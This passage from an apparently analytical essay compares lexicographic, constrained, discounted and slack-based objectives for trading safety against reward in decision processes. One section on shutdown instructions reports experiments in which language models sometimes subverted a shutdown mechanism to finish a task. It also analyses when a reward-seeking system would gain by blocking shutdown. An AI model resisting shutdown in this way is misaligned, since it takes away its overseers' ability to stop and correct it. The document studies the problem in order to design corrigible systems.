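For example, suppose the states form a row: grey, green, red, blue, grey. The agent can stay in either grey state, earning 1 per step in the left one or 10 per step in the right one, without discounting.

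| Start | Direction | Chance of staying safe | Reward if safe | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Left | 0.9 | 3 | (−0.1, 2.7) |
| Green | Right | 0.729 | 10 | (−0.271, 7.29) |
| Red | Left | 0.81 | 2 | (−0.19, 1.62) |
| Red | Right | 0.81 | 20 | (−0.19, 16.2) |

The agent goes left from green, giving up the higher reward. The two directions are equally risky from red, so it goes right there. If an unsafe event instead had a finite penalty below about 27, the agent would go right from green too.

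This does not answer the objection from tiny risks. The agent would still go left from green if each risk were 1 in 100 million and the right-hand state gave a reward of a million per step. If leaving blue were even slightly riskier than leaving green, the agent would go left from red as well. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only aims that can't be traded off, and that such aims may be less common in practice.

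### What survives, and what a risk budget changes

An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and γ below 1, always has a policy that is best from every starting state and doesn't need to randomise or remember the past. Choosing the action with the highest long-run value in each state gives such a policy. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the same results hold for lists if every diagonal entry of each discount matrix is below 1.

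Their own safety model doesn't meet that condition, because its first entry isn't discounted. The conclusion still holds for that model if the rewards are discounted. Choosing one of the safest actions in every state minimises the risk, and choosing among those actions by reward is an ordinary decision problem. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-stage method for maximising long-run average reward while keeping the probability of staying safe as high as possible.

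The missing discount causes a different problem if the process never ends. Suppose every step carries at least some fixed risk. An unsafe event is then certain to happen eventually under any policy, so every policy scores (−1, 0). A policy with a 1% risk per step ties with one with a 50% risk, much as all the drugs tied when a death had a utility of −∞.

The main alternative is a constrained Markov decision process, which has several reward functions. One sets the objective, and the others restrict the permitted policies (Szepesvári, 2020, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*). For example, a designer might maximise reward while keeping the chance of an unsafe event within a fixed limit.

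The best policy sometimes requires randomising. If the agent starts in green, no policy meets a limit of 0.05, and with a limit of 0.3 the agent always goes right. With a limit of 0.2, the best policy is to go right with a probability of about 58%, which uses up the limit exactly.

The best policy can also depend on where the agent might have started. If it is equally likely to start in green or blue, it can always go right and stay within the risk limit of 0.2, because starting in blue is safer and brings the average risk down to about 0.186. But if it finds itself in green and recalculates with the same limit, it will randomise instead.

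This violates independence. Starting from green, going left is better than always going right, because always going right exceeds the limit. Mixing each option with a 50% chance of starting in blue reverses the order. Shakerinava and colleagues say the contrast with lists arises because constrained processes violate both independence and continuity, and they cite *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023).

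A risk limit of at least 1 in 100 million permits the drive to the pharmacy. But the designer has to choose the limit, and one that covers a whole lifetime will eventually run out.

### Discounting an endless series of headaches

Discounting gives an endless series of minor violations a finite total. If each step has a cost of 1, the total is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per day, one headache a day forever adds up to 100, and two a day to 200. One a day starting tomorrow adds up to 99. With lists, one headache a day has a utility of (0, −100), which is better than a death. With hyperreals, its utility is −100ε, which is infinitesimal for any choice of ε. Without discounting, whether the total is infinitesimal depends on that choice.

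The drawback is that a headache in a year's time counts only about a fortieth as much as one today. The method also assumes that the harms don't grow too quickly. If the number of headaches rises by 2% a day, the total is infinite again.

With discounting, a finite penalty for death can sometimes be sufficient. If a death counts as 101 headaches, one death now is worse than one headache a day forever. But two headaches a day forever outweigh it, and because deaths are discounted too, a death 460 days from now counts for less than one headache today.

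One can also read γ as the probability that the process continues for another step. The total of 100 is then the expected number of headaches, with each headache counting the same. But on this reading the process is certain to end, so the problem of infinitely many headaches no longer arises.

### An instruction to shut down

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies lexical priority to AI systems that a person may want to turn off. It cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

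They want a system that never blocks a shutdown when told to shut down and never causes one when told to stay on. They also assume that preferences about shutdown and preferences about the task are independent of each other. The utility of an act is then the sum of a task value and a shutdown value. The shutdown value has to depend on the person's instructions, so the system in effect gets a bonus for obeying.

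A finite bonus for obeying a shutdown must exceed what the system could gain by disobeying. Suppose each task is worth 10 and the bonus is 100. The system obeys if it has nine tasks left, but with eleven it gains more by blocking the shutdown, so the bonus has to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus is always large enough, but it makes the system useless because good and bad work then score the same. Ranking outcomes by a list, with obedience first and the total value of the tasks second, solves both problems.

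The argument shows that lists are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. A finite bonus also works if the total value of future tasks is bounded. With γ = 0.99 and tasks worth at most 10 per step, that total can't exceed 1,000, so any larger bonus is enough. Nayebi's finite weights rely on a similar bound.

Benavoli and colleagues recognise that a robot that gives absolute priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive out for a coffee because of the tiny risk of killing someone. They reply that an instruction to shut down is easier to handle because it is relatively clear and people can prepare for the consequences. For instance, a pilot can take over when an autopilot switches off.

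This helps clarify what counts as obeying, but it doesn't remove the risk of failing to obey. A real robot fetching coffee might have a one-in-a-billion chance of spilling it on the circuit that receives shutdown commands. If the first entry is the probability of obeying future instructions, the robot must leave the coffee where it is. The model avoids this result only because it lets the system choose obedience as directly as it chooses a task, and treats obedience as certain once chosen. One could defend that assumption by applying the rule only to deliberate disobedience, but the rule would then not cover carelessness.

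### Priority from irreversible failure

All these models assume at some point that safety or obedience comes first. Kirk (2026), in *Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, tries to derive this priority instead. The setting is a game that some failure, such as bankruptcy, would end permanently. Payoffs after the failure are undefined, and Kirk argues that any number a theorist assigns to them is arbitrary. The derivation uses three conditions:

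- The ranking of strategies must not depend on payoffs assigned to histories that end in failure.
- Two strategies that might survive forever are equally good if they lead to the same histories, with the same probabilities, given survival.
- Among strategies with the same chances of surviving, and some chance of surviving forever, the one with the highest expected payoff given survival is best.

Kirk concludes that survival must come first and payoff given survival second.

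The conditions don't imply this. Suppose one strategy always takes a safe action, and another tosses a coin once between that action and a fatal one. Given survival, both lead to the same history, so the middle condition makes them equally good, although the second has a 50% chance of failure. Restricting that condition to strategies with equal chances of survival removes the conflict, but then other rankings also satisfy all three conditions. One such ranking ignores the chance of survival and uses only the payoff given survival. Another adds 1,000 times the probability of surviving forever to that payoff, which trades survival against payoff at a finite rate. In a later result, Kirk assumes that any gain in the chance of survival, however small, takes priority over payoff.

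Kirk's ranking makes the problem of tiny risks worse. It compares plans first by their chance of surviving the first step, then by their chance of surviving the first two, and so on. It therefore places a plan that is safe at the first step but certain to fail at the second above a plan with a one-in-a-billion risk of failure at the first step and none afterwards.

Kirk also states that the ranking emerges from ordinary expected utility as the penalty for failure, M, grows without limit. This example contradicts that claim. Under Kirk's penalty formula, the first plan loses a billionth of M and the second loses half of M, so a large enough M always favours the first. Kirk does mention threshold rules as a coherent alternative that doesn't prioritise tiny gains in survival.

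### Slack between the levels

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, consider a strict order too rigid because it forbids accepting even a minimal risk in return for a large saving. In their model, the agent first works out the best value it could achieve for the top objective. It may then fall short of that value by up to a fixed amount, called slack, if this improves the next objective. They apply the model to a car that can drive itself on some roads. If the driver is tired, using those roads comes first, with no slack. Otherwise travel time comes first, perhaps with some slack to allow more self-driving.

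Slack is relative to the best available option. In an example from *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024), slack would let someone arrive up to 20% later than the fastest possible time, whereas an absolute threshold would require arriving within 30 minutes. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) points out an advantage of slack, which is that under mild assumptions it always leaves at least one policy, while a fixed constraint may be impossible to satisfy.

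A slack of 2 in 100 million permits the pharmacy drive. If it covers a whole policy, it permits two such drives and forbids the third. If it applies to each step separately, the risks accumulate. Wray and colleagues show that a slack of η per step can add up to η/(1 − γ), the same sum as for the endless headaches. To guarantee a total of at most δ, they set η = (1 − γ)δ. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 2 in 100 million, each step gets only 2 in 10 billion, too little for even one drive. Tercan and Prabhu report that slacks small enough to provide a guarantee are generally too tight to express what users want.

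The learning algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) use slack for a different reason: an agent that learns by trial and error can only estimate values. The agent treats actions as tied on the top objective if their estimated values differ by less than a small tolerance τ. The algorithms are guaranteed to learn a strictly lexicographic policy only if τ is smaller than every real difference in value between two actions, and a designer usually can't know those differences in advance. With a larger τ, the eventual loss on the top objective is still at most τ/(1 − γ).

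Independence fails when slack is large enough to permit real trade-offs. In an example from Miura and colleagues, one route has costs of 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and another has costs of 1 and 0. With a slack of 0.3, the agent may not take the second route outright, but it may take it with a probability of 0.3, which lowers the expected cost on the second objective from 1 to 0.7. So the first route is better than the second, yet a mixture of the two is better than the first. This violates independence, which requires a mixture of a better option and a worse one to be worse than the better option.

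Slack can also prevent the agent's choices from fitting any ranking. Suppose again that option A carries no risk of a death and two headaches, B a risk of 0.6 in a million and one headache, and C a risk of 1.2 in a million and no headaches. Suppose also that the slack is 1 in a million and the agent doesn't randomise. If only B and C are available, the agent chooses C, because its risk is within the slack of B's. If A is available too, the lowest possible risk is zero, so C is no longer allowed and the agent chooses B. Adding A, which the agent doesn't choose, reverses its choice between B and C.
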